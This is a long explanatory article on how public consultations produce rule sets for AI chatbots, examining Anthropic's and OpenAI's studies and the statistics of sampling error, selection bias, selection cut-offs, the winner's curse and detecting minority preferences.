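# How AI rules drawn from public consultations depend on sample size, weighting and who takes part

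## How a consultation becomes a rule set, and where the choice of participants enters

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to follow written rules on matters such as which requests to refuse, how to handle disputed political questions and when to admit doubt. Company employees usually write these rules, but since 2023 a few developers have also asked the public. A consultation here means an organised process that asks members of the public how an AI system should behave. It produces either a rule set, which the developer Anthropic calls a constitution, or a list of changes to an existing rule set.

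The two consultations described below each had about 1,000 participants, who stood in for all adults in the United States in one case and everyone who uses OpenAI's products in the other. A different thousand people might have produced different rules. How different depends partly on statistics that pollsters have long understood, and partly on steps that ordinary polls lack, such as having participants write questions for one another.

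A consultation runs through roughly seven steps:

1. The organisers define a target population, the people whose views the rule set should reflect.
2. They recruit a participant pool, the people who actually take part.
3. Participants write statements (short proposed rules or opinions), or the organisers prepare the material themselves.
4. Participants vote on the statements, or rank examples of an AI system's answers.
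5. The organisers keep the statements that reach a cut-off, the level of support needed to go further.
6. They edit and merge what is left. A statement that has come through selection and editing is a principle.
7. A developer trains a model on the list of principles, or amends the specification it already has.

Views missing early in a consultation tend to stay missing. If nobody in the participant pool holds a view and the organisers do not supply it, it never becomes a statement, and careful counting later cannot recover it.

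### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran the earlier of the two consultations in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, and the votes were released with it. The target population was US adults, and a survey company recruited 1,002 of them to match the country on age, gender, income and geography. Two screening questions let in only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. According to Anthropic's post of the same title, the team also considered recruiting through social media adverts, its own contacts, and a snowball sample starting from affinity groups such as Black in AI.

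The voting took place on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements at the start because participants in pilots without examples had often misunderstood the task. Seven of the 21 were modelled on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before they could add their own.

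Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements open to voting. Moderators, rather than voters, therefore excluded about three quarters of the statements, though some of those were duplicates or nonsense.

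The answers form a vote matrix: a row for each participant, a column for each statement, and in each cell an agree, a disagree, a pass or nothing at all. Participants cast 38,252 votes. If all of these fell on the 275 open statements, the average statement had 139 votes and about 14% of the cells held an answer. (The official average of 34 votes per person looks like a slip. Dividing 38,252 votes by 1,002 people gives 38; 34 is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

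To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues ranked them by group-aware consensus, a Polis score that multiplies together a statement's estimated agreement rates in each opinion group. The pool had two such groups, and scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The team based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, because they wanted a list of similar length so that their unmodified training method would be likely to work. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

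A cutoff set this way selects statements by rank, whatever score it falls at. A statement can therefore lose its place even if its own support is unchanged, because a new set of participants may support other statements more. Since the cutoff of 0.723 is just above the median, many statements probably score close to others on the opposite side of it.

Three people then merged overlapping statements by hand, working separately and settling disagreements by consensus, which reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four. They also reworded the statements as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful", because Anthropic's training method has a grader model use each principle to pick the better of two answers. After merging, an idea that dozens of participants proposed counts once, the same as an idea that one participant proposed.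 Anthropic concedes that keeping the repeats would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is unsure whether it made the right choice.

Some statements, including "AI should have emotion", were excluded because they had too little support. Others were excluded because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. These included two opposing statements from the organisers' starting list, one ranking the common good above individual rights and the other ranking individual liberty above collective welfare.

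Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) compares the resulting 75 principles with the company's own 58 and reports an overlap in concepts of roughly 50%. The public list puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. These differences are only weak evidence that it matters who writes the rules, because the lists came from different procedures as well as different people. Anthropic's staff, for example, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to what another thousand Americans would have produced. Anthropic later trained one model on each list.

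*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern. The scoring partly answers this objection for participants, because a statement that one opinion group rejects gets a low score however large the other group is, but it does nothing for people who didn't take part.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

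OpenAI's consultation began with its existing Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and were originally from more than 50 countries. All could read English. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts of the kind a user might type, ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking, but did not review the Spec itself.

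The organisers had used language models to help prepare all of this material. The prompts came from sections of the Spec on which people might reasonably differ, such as fairness, empathy and erotica, according to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from the same study. On average, about 17 people worked on each prompt.

To find where participants' preferences differed from the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to the Spec's text. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

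OpenAI had to interpret those gaps to turn them into rules, where Anthropic's team had used a score, and it tried two procedures. In the automated one, researchers used a reasoning model to find patterns in the disagreements and propose amendments, then kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the material and drafted amendments, then used a model to check whether the participants' written reasons supported or refuted each draft. The researcher noticed points the automated procedure missed, such as that participants would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read the reasons of a hundred thousand people.

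The proposals then went to internal review, so support among participants did not guarantee a change. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Reviewers weighed risks that rankings of single answers could not show, such as mass manipulation. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults as the two main areas where the company did not adopt proposed changes.

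OpenAI acknowledges several limitations. The pool was small relative to the world's population, the choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias. The ranker's interpretation of the Spec depends on the model it uses. Participants judged each case in isolation, without making trade-offs between principles. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so it may have misread what they meant.

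### Sampling error and selection bias

A participant pool can misrepresent its target population by chance or because of how participants were selected. Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample's answer and the population's. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the people who take part and the target population, and a larger sample does not remove it.

In an invented example loosely based on Anthropic's screening questions, 60% of adults would pass the screen, and 80% of them support a certain statement. Support among the other 40% of adults is 55%, so support in the whole population is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%. If the cut-off is a simple 75% agreement, the statement should fail.

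If 100 adults are drawn at random, without the screen, the result will usually fall between 61% and 79%, and in about one draw out of six it will reach 75% by chance. With 10,000 adults, the result usually varies by only about one percentage point either way, and it practically never reaches 75% by chance.

If the screen is applied before the sample is drawn, the results scatter around 80%. The statement then passes about nine times in ten with a pool of 100 and practically every time with a pool of 10,000, so the extra participants only make the wrong result more likely.

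Nobody measured how large the real gap was in 2023. Huang and colleagues assumed that their screen would not overly bias the sample, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March of that year. But the screen required people to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it, a much stricter condition than having heard of ChatGPT, so it probably excluded more of the country than that figure suggests. The team used the screen because pilots without it drew spam and off-topic submissions. The excluded adults may hold much the same views as everyone else on how chatbots should behave. Familiarity with a technology need not affect opinions on whether it should be honest, though it seems more likely to affect opinions on whether it should give medical advice.

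### Where participants shape the result

The choice of participants first affects which statements are proposed. One of the 75 public principles is that answers should suit people with disabilities. None of the 21 starting statements mentions disability, and Anthropic's own constitution has no close match, so the principle came from a participant. A different thousand people might not have included anyone who thought of it, or that person might have given up before the thirtieth vote.

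In OpenAI's study the organisers held most of that power, because participants could rank only the answers they were given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study with 15,000 people in five countries, found far more variation in human preferences than in the responses of 21 language models. When the candidate answers are similar, people who want different things cannot show it by ranking them. OpenAI's team tried to avoid this by prompting a model for answers from differing points of view, which should help, although the model still had to generate those points of view.

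The estimated support for each statement also depends on who takes part. On average, only 139 of the 1,002 participants voted on a statement, and different groups voted on different statements. Replacing participants changes these estimates even if the population's opinion stays the same.

The opinion groups also depend on who takes part. Polis computes them from participants' votes, so a different pool might split along a different line, or into three groups, and the scores would change as a result.

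Weighting can also change a result, even with the same participants. Each person in Anthropic's consultation had an equal vote. Huang and colleagues could not match the pool to the country on race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also left demographic data out of their analysis, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. If they had given some participants more weight to make up for people who were missing, a statement near 0.723 could have crossed that threshold in either direction. Hitzig and colleagues likewise say that, for their own material, different populations and ways of aggregating lead to different results.

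More exactly, the question is which principles would remain if the consultation were repeated with other people but the same target population, cut-off rule and editing. The other people could be another draw by the same method, in which case only chance separates the two pools, or they could be people whom the method would have missed. If the new participants write their own statements, hardly any sentence will recur word for word, so someone has to decide which ideas match, as Anthropic's staff did when they arrived at their 50%. If the list of statements stays fixed and only the voters change, the principles that remain can simply be counted.

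Huang and colleagues reported a single run and left sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices to future work. Because they released the votes, anyone can redo the scoring with some participants left out or weighted differently. OpenAI released its data too, but recomputing the rankings would repeat only the first half of its process. A full rerun would also need the researcher who drafted the amendments and the reviewers who decided which to accept.

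## Sample size and the selection cut-off

On Polis, each participant votes on only a small part of the list of statements, so how precisely the organisers can estimate support for a statement depends on how many people voted on it. A consultation with 1,000 participants therefore gives a less precise estimate for each statement than a national opinion poll of the same size, where every respondent answers nearly every question.

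If n participants each vote on v of s statements, the average statement gets n × v / s votes. For Anthropic's consultation, this is the 139 votes mentioned earlier. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes sparser voting in a Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, where participants submitted 197 comments and each voted on 10.57 of them on average. At that rate, 1,000 participants would give each comment an average of about 54 votes.

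Recruiting more people raises the average number of votes per statement only if the list of statements grows more slowly than the number of participants. Anthropic's consultation had about one open statement for every 3.6 participants. If a consultation ten times as large produced statements at the same rate, each statement would still get an average of 139 votes. Participants in a larger consultation would probably repeat each other more, and moderators would remove the repeats, so the average would rise somewhat, but by much less than tenfold. Organisers can also close the list to new statements early, but this excludes the ideas of everyone who arrives later.

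### The chance of passing a cut-off

Let p be the share of the target population that agrees with a statement, and let m be the number of randomly chosen people who vote on it. The observed support varies around p from one sample to the next. The typical size of that variation is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / m)

The size of the population does not appear in the formula, which holds as long as the population is much larger than the sample. If the cut-off is c, the statement's chance of selection is approximately

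q = Φ((p − c) / SE)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors.

With 140 votes, the standard error for a statement with 74% true support is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 140), or 3.7 percentage points. If the cut-off is 70%, the statement's true support is 1.08 standard errors above it, which gives the statement an 86% chance of selection (about 88% by an exact binomial count). It would therefore be rejected in roughly one consultation out of seven, even though its true support is above the cut-off. Two independent consultations give the same result if both select the statement (0.86² = 0.74) or both reject it (0.14² = 0.02), which happens about 76% of the time.

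The same calculation for other levels of support and other numbers of votes, always with a cut-off of 70%:

| True support | Votes | Standard error (points) | Chance of selection | Chance that two consultations disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 5.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 140 | 2.5 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 560 | 1.3 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 74% | 35 | 7.4 | 71% | 42% |
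| 74% | 140 | 3.7 | 86% | 24% |
| 74% | 560 | 1.9 | 98% | 3% |
| 66% | 35 | 8.0 | 31% | 43% |
| 66% | 140 | 4.0 | 16% | 27% |
| 66% | 560 | 2.0 | 2% | 4% |

A statement with 90% support is almost certain to pass a 70% cut-off, even with 35 votes. Statements near the cut-off need many more votes to measure precisely enough, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. A statement with exactly 70% support passes half the time however many people vote. Extra votes only narrow the range of support in which selection is uncertain. With 140 votes, statements with true support between about 64% and 76% have between a 5% and a 95% chance of selection. With 560 votes, that range is about 67% to 73%.

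Statements submitted late tend to get fewer votes than average, because only participants who arrive afterwards can vote on them. According to the table, a statement with 66% true support, which is below the cut-off, has a 31% chance of being selected with 35 votes and a 16% chance with 140. A statement with 74% true support, which is above the cut-off, is less likely to be selected with 35 votes than with 140.

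Huang and colleagues applied their cut-off of 0.723 to group-aware consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of two opinion groups. Each rate uses only part of the votes, so the score has a larger error than the simple share of all voters who agree. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, the score is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. With 70 votes from each group, its standard error is about 0.05, compared with 0.038 for a simple share of 0.72 from 140 votes. The median statement scored 0.70, less than half a standard error below the cut-off.

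Academic tests of AI constitutions often use even fewer judgments. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares constitutions generated by two algorithms. In it, 51 people judged the two constitutions as wholes, and another 50 each judged six individual principles. With 51 judgments, the estimated share of people who prefer one constitution has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

Some of the variation comes from people who would answer differently if asked again. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), US adults had to choose between pairs of values, such as safety and honesty, and saw each pair twice, with the order reversed. On average, they made the same choice both times for about 79% of the pairs. The standard error allows for this, since a voter who would agree half the time adds, on average, half as much to p as one who would always agree. But because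 answers change, asking the same thousand people again would not reproduce the same list.

### How many principles change between two runs

Suppose the organisers repeat the whole vote with a new random sample and keep the list of statements as it was. A statement appears in the first result only with probability q(1 − q), and in the second only with the same probability, so the two runs differ on it with probability 2q(1 − q). Adding this up over all statements gives the expected number of differences:

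expected turnover = sum over statements of 2q(1 − q)

The sum holds even though the same people vote on many statements. If a run draws unusually permissive participants, many statements will pass together. This makes the turnover less predictable but doesn't change its expected value.

If 80 statements have 90% support and 20 have 74%, each with 140 votes, the two runs differ on about five statements. Practically all of that expected difference comes from the 20 statements with 74% support, which contribute 0.24 each. The total depends on how many statements lie close to the cut-off and hardly changes with the number of popular ones.

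If statements lie evenly around the cut-off, with d statements per percentage point of support, the sum is approximately 1.13 × d × SE, with SE in percentage points. As an invented example, suppose d is five, so that 100 statements lie between 60% and 80% support. With 140 votes per statement, the standard error at the cut-off is 3.9 points, and each run selects roughly 11 statements that the other does not, so the two runs differ on about 22. With 35 votes per statement they differ on about 44, and with 560 on about 11. Calculating the figure for a real consultation requires estimating each q from the votes, for which bootstrap procedures exist.

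Organisers could make the selection more reliable with the same number of votes by collecting more of them on statements near the cut-off. In the example, 275 statements with 140 votes each use 38,500 votes. If the 175 statements far from the cut-off got 35 votes each, the remaining 100 could have about 324 each. That would cut the standard error for those 100 from 3.9 to 2.5 points and the turnover by about a third. The real improvement would be smaller, because nobody knows in advance which statements lie near the cut-off, and 35 votes each are enough to identify them only roughly.

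Halpern and colleagues study a related scheme, in which the software shows each new participant the statements that look most promising given earlier votes, but they aim to ensure that every sufficiently large group of like-minded participants approves of at least one statement on the final list. They prove that methods which fix in advance who sees what can need a number of participants that grows with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Their adaptive method needs a number that grows only a little faster than the number of statements, but that also grows with the sixth power of the list's length. For 95 items, that power is more than 700 billion. The proof is therefore of little direct use for a list as long as a constitution, although the method did well on real Polis data with few voters. Another drawback of steering is that early participants influence which statements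 later ones vote on.

### A fixed cut-off and a fixed-length list

So far each statement has had to clear 70% on its own, whereas Anthropic's list had a fixed length of 95 ideas.

A change in who takes part affects the two rules differently. Suppose the new participants' agreement with every statement is 3 points higher. With five statements per point of agreement, about 15 more statements pass a fixed cut-off. A fixed-length rule selects the same list as before because the ranking hasn't changed. If the new participants instead write ten additional statements that almost everyone supports, a fixed cut-off adds those ten to the list, while a fixed-length rule adds them and drops ten others.

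Chance variation alone affects the selection rules in much the same way. When many statements compete, the score of the lowest-scoring statement admitted changes little between runs, and the turnover formula still works with that score as c. But each statement that enters a fixed-length list pushes another out. The list also no longer guarantees a minimum level of support. If participants reject most of what they see, the rule fills the remaining places with unpopular statements.

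### Overestimated support

Organisers often publish the support that each selected principle received. Those figures are too high on average, because a statement is more likely to pass the cut-off if its sample happens to overstate its support. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025) describes it for experiments with many treatments, where the estimates that researchers pick for being large tend to exceed the true effects.

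A statement with 66% true support and 140 votes passes a 70% cut-off in 16% of consultations. It passes only when the sample overestimates its support, and its observed support in those consultations averages about 72%, six points too high. A statement with 74% true support usually passes. Its observed support averages about 75% when it passes and about 68% when it fails, so the organisers underestimate support for a statement they have left out.

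Averaged over a whole list, the effect is modest. If true support is spread evenly from 0% to 100% and every statement has 140 votes, measured support for the selected statements is about half a percentage point too high on average, because most of them are far from the cut-off. The error is concentrated in the statements that only just passed it.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two gaps that are both called the winner's curse. The first is between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value. The second is between that estimate and the true value of the best available option. For a rule set, the first gap concerns whether the published support figures are accurate, and the second bears on whether a better statement was left out. Correcting the published figures does not restore a statement that was wrongly left out.

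One partial remedy is shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards a common value and pulls noisier estimates further. A simple version adds one imaginary agree vote and one imaginary disagree vote to each statement. Before this addition, a statement with 22 agreements out of 30 votes (73.3%) ranks above one with 102 out of 140 (72.9%). Adding the votes changes the figures to 71.9% and 72.5%, which reverses the order. If all statements have the same number of votes, shrinkage changes the published figures but not the ranking, so a fixed-length list contains the same statements.

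*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) keeps the estimate and corrects its margin of error, using a method that adapts to how strong the selection was. The method extends to the top k candidates and to near-winners, so it would cover both a fixed-length list and the statements just below it. Organisers with money left could avoid the problem more simply by having a new random sample vote on the finished list.

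### What learning theory adds

The formulas above each apply to a single statement. Computer scientists have also studied how large a sample must be for a collective decision as a whole to hold for the population.

The number of votes that must be sampled to identify the winner of a single-winner election depends mainly on how close the race is. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, define the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that must change to alter the winner, and calculate how many random votes are needed when the margin is at least a share ε of all votes. For plurality with a runoff, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that at most (27/ε²) ln(4/δ) sampled votes are needed, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With a 10% margin and a 5% chance of error,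 that is about 11,800 votes, regardless of the size of the electorate.

A rule set usually has no such margin. With five statements per percentage point, the last statement admitted and the first one rejected are about 0.2 points apart. If a statement lies 0.1 points from the cut-off, putting it on the correct side 95% of the time would take more than half a million votes on that statement alone. No realistic consultation can settle every place on the list, so a useful guarantee has to be about the list's overall quality.

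Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, prove a guarantee of that kind for citizens' panels. They represent each person's dissatisfaction with an option as a distance, and let the panel pick the option with the smallest total distance to its members. A uniformly random panel of order ε⁻² ln(k/ε) people is enough to choose among k options so that the population's expected dissatisfaction is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. The required panel size again does not depend on the population size. But in this model every panel member has a view on every option, whereas the vote matrix of a consultation is mostly empty.

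Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, allows for the empty cells. The data in Qiu's model are person-issue pairs: each draw picks an issue at random, according to its importance, and a random person's answer to it. A "profile" is a complete set of collective answers, one for each issue. Its sample utility is the share of the drawn answers that it matches, and its population utility is the share it would match if everyone answered everything. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the two utilities differ by no more than ε, for every permitted profile at once, if the number of pairs is at least

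(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is an unspecified constant, not the cut-off, so the formula shows how fast the required number of votes grows but doesn't give the number itself. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the choice is. For a rule set, it is the size of the largest group of statements from which the organisers could publish any subset, including all or none. If they may publish any selection from 275 statements, V is 275. If the list must contain exactly 95 statements, V is 95, because the list can't include 96. Fixing the length at 95 therefore lowers the number of votes this bound requires to about a third or less.

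The guarantee has to hold for every profile at once because of the winner's curse. Qiu notes that when a mechanism picks the profile with the highest sample utility, that utility becomes a biased estimate of the population's. Majority voting on the sample still yields a profile within 2ε of the best one available.

Majority voting sets the cut-off at 50%. Qiu also proves a version for scoring rules, which can set a higher one. Suppose an included statement earns 0.3 points for each person who agrees and loses 0.7 for each who does not, while an excluded statement earns nothing. The highest-scoring list then consists of exactly the statements with more than 70% support. In this version, the required number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements, so the votes needed per statement stay about the same as the list gets longer. This agrees with the simpler calculation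 at the start.

Qiu's result concerns the average over all issues and does not guarantee anything about a particular one. In the example with 22 differences between runs, each run's list falls only about 0.14 percentage points per statement below the best possible list on this score, because the statements that change places have nearly equal support. This turnover seems harmless if the organisers only want a list that people broadly support. It seems less so if they care what the rules say, because two statements with 71% support may have nothing else in common. For example, a principle about creativity could replace one about disability with hardly any change in the score.

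Qiu also assumes that every pair is a separate random draw. But in Anthropic's consultation each person cast about 38 votes, so the 38,252 votes carry less information about the population than the same number of independent pairs would.

### The assumption of random sampling

Every result in this section assumes that the voters are a random sample of the target population. Consultations on AI rules rarely have one, and Anthropic's screened survey panel was not one. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* is more recent and larger, with 1,789 participants, but it recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. It included at least 100 people at each of five points on the political spectrum. Such quotas guarantee variety in the chosen characteristic, but conservatives on Prolific may still differ from conservatives elsewhere.

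If support for a statement is b points higher among panel members than in the population, its chance of selection becomes Φ((p + b − c) / SE), where p is support in the population, c is the cut-off and SE is the standard error. With a bias of 4 points and 140 votes, the typical total error is √(4² + 3.7²), or about 5.4 points. Four times as many votes would reduce it to 4.4 points, but no number of votes would reduce it below 4. With this bias, a statement with 66% support in the population has an even chance of passing a 70% cut-off, regardless of the number of votes.

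For an opt-in panel, m also overstates the precision if the organisers weight participants to correct the imbalance, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. Two consultations that recruit from the same panel share its bias. They may select nearly the same statements, and the turnover formula will describe their differences well, even if both lists differ from what the target population would have chosen.

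## Detecting the preferences of minorities

A statement with 70% support overall could have only 30% support in a group that makes up 5% of participants and 72% among everyone else. Organisers who look only at the overall figure cannot see this difference. The group might be demographic, such as people with disabilities, or it might be people who share an uncommon view.

A consultation can detect that a minority wants or opposes a rule only if someone proposes the rule and the moderators approve it. Enough members of the minority then have to vote on it, and their votes have to differ from everyone else's by more than chance would explain. If any of these conditions isn't met, the organisers see the same result as if the minority had no distinct preference.

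### Whether anyone proposes the rule

Most people who take part in a Polis conversation only vote. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found that 15.8% of participants had submitted a statement. Gelauff searched the web for public mentions of Polis conversations, downloaded the votes, and had 271 conversations after removing duplicates. The main analysis covers the 119 that had at least 100 voters, a clear voting period and no sign of tampering. These contain about 113,600 participants and 6.5 million votes, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements per conversation.

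Suppose that 1% of the population hold a certain view, that they write as often as anyone else, and that they always mention the view when they write. A randomly chosen participant then proposes it with probability 0.01 × 0.158, or 0.00158. The chance that none of 1,000 participants does so is

(1 − 0.00158)^1000 = 0.21

A consultation of this size would miss a view held by 1% of people about one time in five. The chance of missing it falls to 4% if 2% of people hold the view, and rises to 45% if 0.5% do. To reduce the chance of missing a view held by 1% of people to 5%, the organisers would need about 1,900 participants.

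Interview researchers use the same reasoning to decide how many people to talk to. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* reviews this work, which shows that small samples pick up only the most common themes. Everyone interviewed gives an answer, so about 300 interviews give a 95% chance of including at least one person with a view held by 1% of people. A Polis consultation needs over six times as many people for the same chance, because five out of six write nothing.

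The figure of 15.8% may not carry over to consultations about AI. Nearly 30% of Gelauff's participants come from a single conversation, run by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, so the habits of its supporters strongly affect the average. Polis also recognises people by a cookie and counts anyone who clears it as a new participant. People recruited by survey companies seem to write more. Anthropic's 1,002 participants wrote an average of 1.1 statements each, while the average in Gelauff's data is about 0.4, even when the organisers' own statements are counted. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes another Polis consultation in which just over 1,000 Americans wrote about 1,300 statements. If half the participants in a consultation of this size write something, the chance of missing a view held by 1% of them is below 1%.

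But a Polis statement is short and usually contains a single idea, and people with an uncommon view may prefer to write about something else. If they mention it only one time in four, the chance that nobody proposes it rises from 21% to 67%. It is also unclear whether minorities write as often as others. The Polis screen invites participants to add perspectives they find missing, which should encourage people with unusual views. However, Gelauff found that 84% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70% of those the organisers had prepared. Participants may word their statements to suit what they expect others to accept, or most of their ideas may simply be popular.

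Anthropic required participants to vote 30 times before writing a proposal, which probably also reduced the number of proposals. Huang and colleagues say the rule helped to reduce duplicates and nonsense. In Gelauff's data, half of all participants cast 28 votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back for another. A 30-vote rule would have prevented most of these people from writing a proposal, unless the list had fewer than 30 items.

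Moderators then reject some of the statements people write. Gelauff divides the conversations into "exhaustible" ones, where participants tended to answer most of the statements available to them, and "open-ended" ones, where they answered a small part. Moderators rejected 48.3% of all participants' statements in exhaustible conversations and 44.8% in open-ended ones. The median conversation had a lower rejection rate, 14.0% for exhaustible conversations and 30.1% for open-ended ones, because moderators tended to reject a larger share of statements in the conversations with the most submissions.

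If moderators remove 14% of proposals, the chance that a view held by 1% of people never reaches the voters rises from 21% to 26%. If they remove 45%, it rises to 42%. These estimates treat each rejection as independent. The true chance is lower when moderators delete a duplicate and keep the original, and higher when they consider an idea off-topic and delete every version of it.

Some evidence suggests that moderators do not mainly target unpopular opinions. Gelauff examined 1,212 statements that had at least ten votes before moderators rejected them. These statements drew 9.3 points less agreement than others from the same conversations, mostly because participants passed on them more often. The increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have found the rejected statements unclear or irrelevant more than objectionable. The comparison does not cover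 statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted.

Polis does not show participants whether moderators accepted their statements, so they have no reason to try again with better wording. Huang and colleagues partly made up for this by rewriting unclear submissions where they could. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users. Rewriting keeps more ideas in the vote, but it takes staff time and relies on moderators to understand what the participant meant.

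### How many members of the minority vote

A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 participants has 50 members. If 140 participants vote on a statement, about 7 of them will belong to the group, though the number will usually fall between 3 and 12 by chance. A group that makes up 1% of participants will supply one or two votes.

Having each person vote more doesn't help if the list of statements grows even faster. Kroner Dale and colleagues' participants cast 77 votes each on average, twice as many as Anthropic's. But their votes were spread over around 1,150 statements instead of 275, so the average statement got only about 76 votes, about four of them from a group making up 5% of participants. The median in Gelauff's conversations was similar, at 79 votes per statement.

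In exhaustible conversations, the median participant answered 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in open-ended ones. The main reason was that exhaustible conversations had fewer statements, with a median of 85 compared with 208. Participants put in similar effort in their first session, casting a median of 33 votes in exhaustible conversations and 27 in open-ended ones, and taking a little under four minutes in both. Gelauff had to estimate which statements were available when each participant arrived, so the percentages are approximate.

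If the pool included 50 minority members, each statement would get about 46 minority votes at 93% coverage and seven or eight at 15%. In Anthropic's consultation, about 14% of the vote matrix was filled in, which is similar to the coverage of an open-ended conversation.

Polis also automatically records the writer of a statement as agreeing with it. One such vote hardly matters among 140, but it is a seventh of the votes from a group with seven voters. Gelauff used writers' other votes to predict their real opinions of their own statements. This was possible for about half of the statements, and in 18.5% of those cases the writer was predicted to disagree, perhaps because people sometimes submit a position to see how others react. Organisers can avoid the problem by leaving the automatic votes out of their analysis.

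### The chance of detecting a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size detects a difference that really exists. Suppose that support for a statement differs by 20 percentage points between a 5% group and everyone else. The organisers use an ordinary two-sided test, which reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. If a members of the group and b other people vote, the standard error of the measured gap is at most

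SE = √(0.25/a + 0.25/b)

The value 0.25 is the highest that p(1 − p) can reach, when support is 50%. The power is then approximately

power = Φ(0.20 / SE − 1.96)

If all 1,000 participants vote on the statement, a is 50 and b is 950. The standard error is 0.073, so the gap is 2.76 standard errors and the power is Φ(0.80), or about 79%. If only 140 vote, a is 7 and b is 133. The standard error is 0.194, so the gap is 1.03 standard errors and the power is Φ(−0.93), or about 18%.

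The same calculation for groups of other sizes, always with a gap of 20 points:

| Group's share of participants | Members among 140 voters | Power with 140 votes | Members among 1,000 voters | Power with 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 or 2 | 7% | 10 | 24% |
| 5% | 7 | 18% | 50 | 79% |
| 10% | 14 | 29% | 100 | 97% |
| 20% | 28 | 47% | 200 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70 | 66% | 500 | over 99.9% |

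The chance of detecting a gap between a minority and other voters depends mostly on the number of minority voters. To detect a 20-point gap 80% of the time, organisers need about 50 votes from the minority, even if the number of other voters is unlimited. For a 10-point gap, they need about 200.

With only seven minority voters, the formula is rough, and the chance of detecting a gap depends heavily on its direction. If 70% of the minority and 90% of everyone else agree with a statement, an exact test detects the difference about 30% of the time. If 90% of the minority and 70% of everyone else agree, the test hardly ever detects it. Even if all seven minority voters agree, the chance that seven people from the majority would all agree too is 0.7⁷, or 8%, which is above the 5% threshold. A consultation of this size can therefore sometimes show that a minority objects to a popular rule, but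 almost never that it particularly wants one.

Suppose a 5% group supports a rule by 20 points more than everyone else, and the 1% of the population who would think of proposing it belong to this group. The rule has a 58% to 74% chance of reaching the voters, depending on the moderators. With 140 votes, the formula gives a power of 18%, so overall the organisers would detect the group's preference in about 10% to 13% of consultations.

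With 140 votes, a measured gap has to reach 38 points to pass the test, so anyone who does detect the real 20-point gap will overestimate it, reporting a gap at least almost twice as wide. This is again an example of the winner's curse, and a severe one.

Some disagreements would not appear in the votes however many people took part. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses open-ended answers to show that people can appear to share a value, such as truthfulness, while defining it in conflicting ways. Members of a minority may agree that an AI system should be truthful but mean something different by it, and the vote matrix would show only that they agreed.

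### False differences

An organiser who compares one minority with everyone else on all 275 statements at the 5% level will find about 14 significant differences even if none is real. If 20 of the statements have a real 20-point gap and each statement gets 140 votes, the organiser will detect three or four of these gaps and about 13 false ones, so nearly four out of five reported differences will be false. If all 1,000 participants vote on every statement, the organiser will find about 16 of the 20 real differences, but still about 13 false ones.

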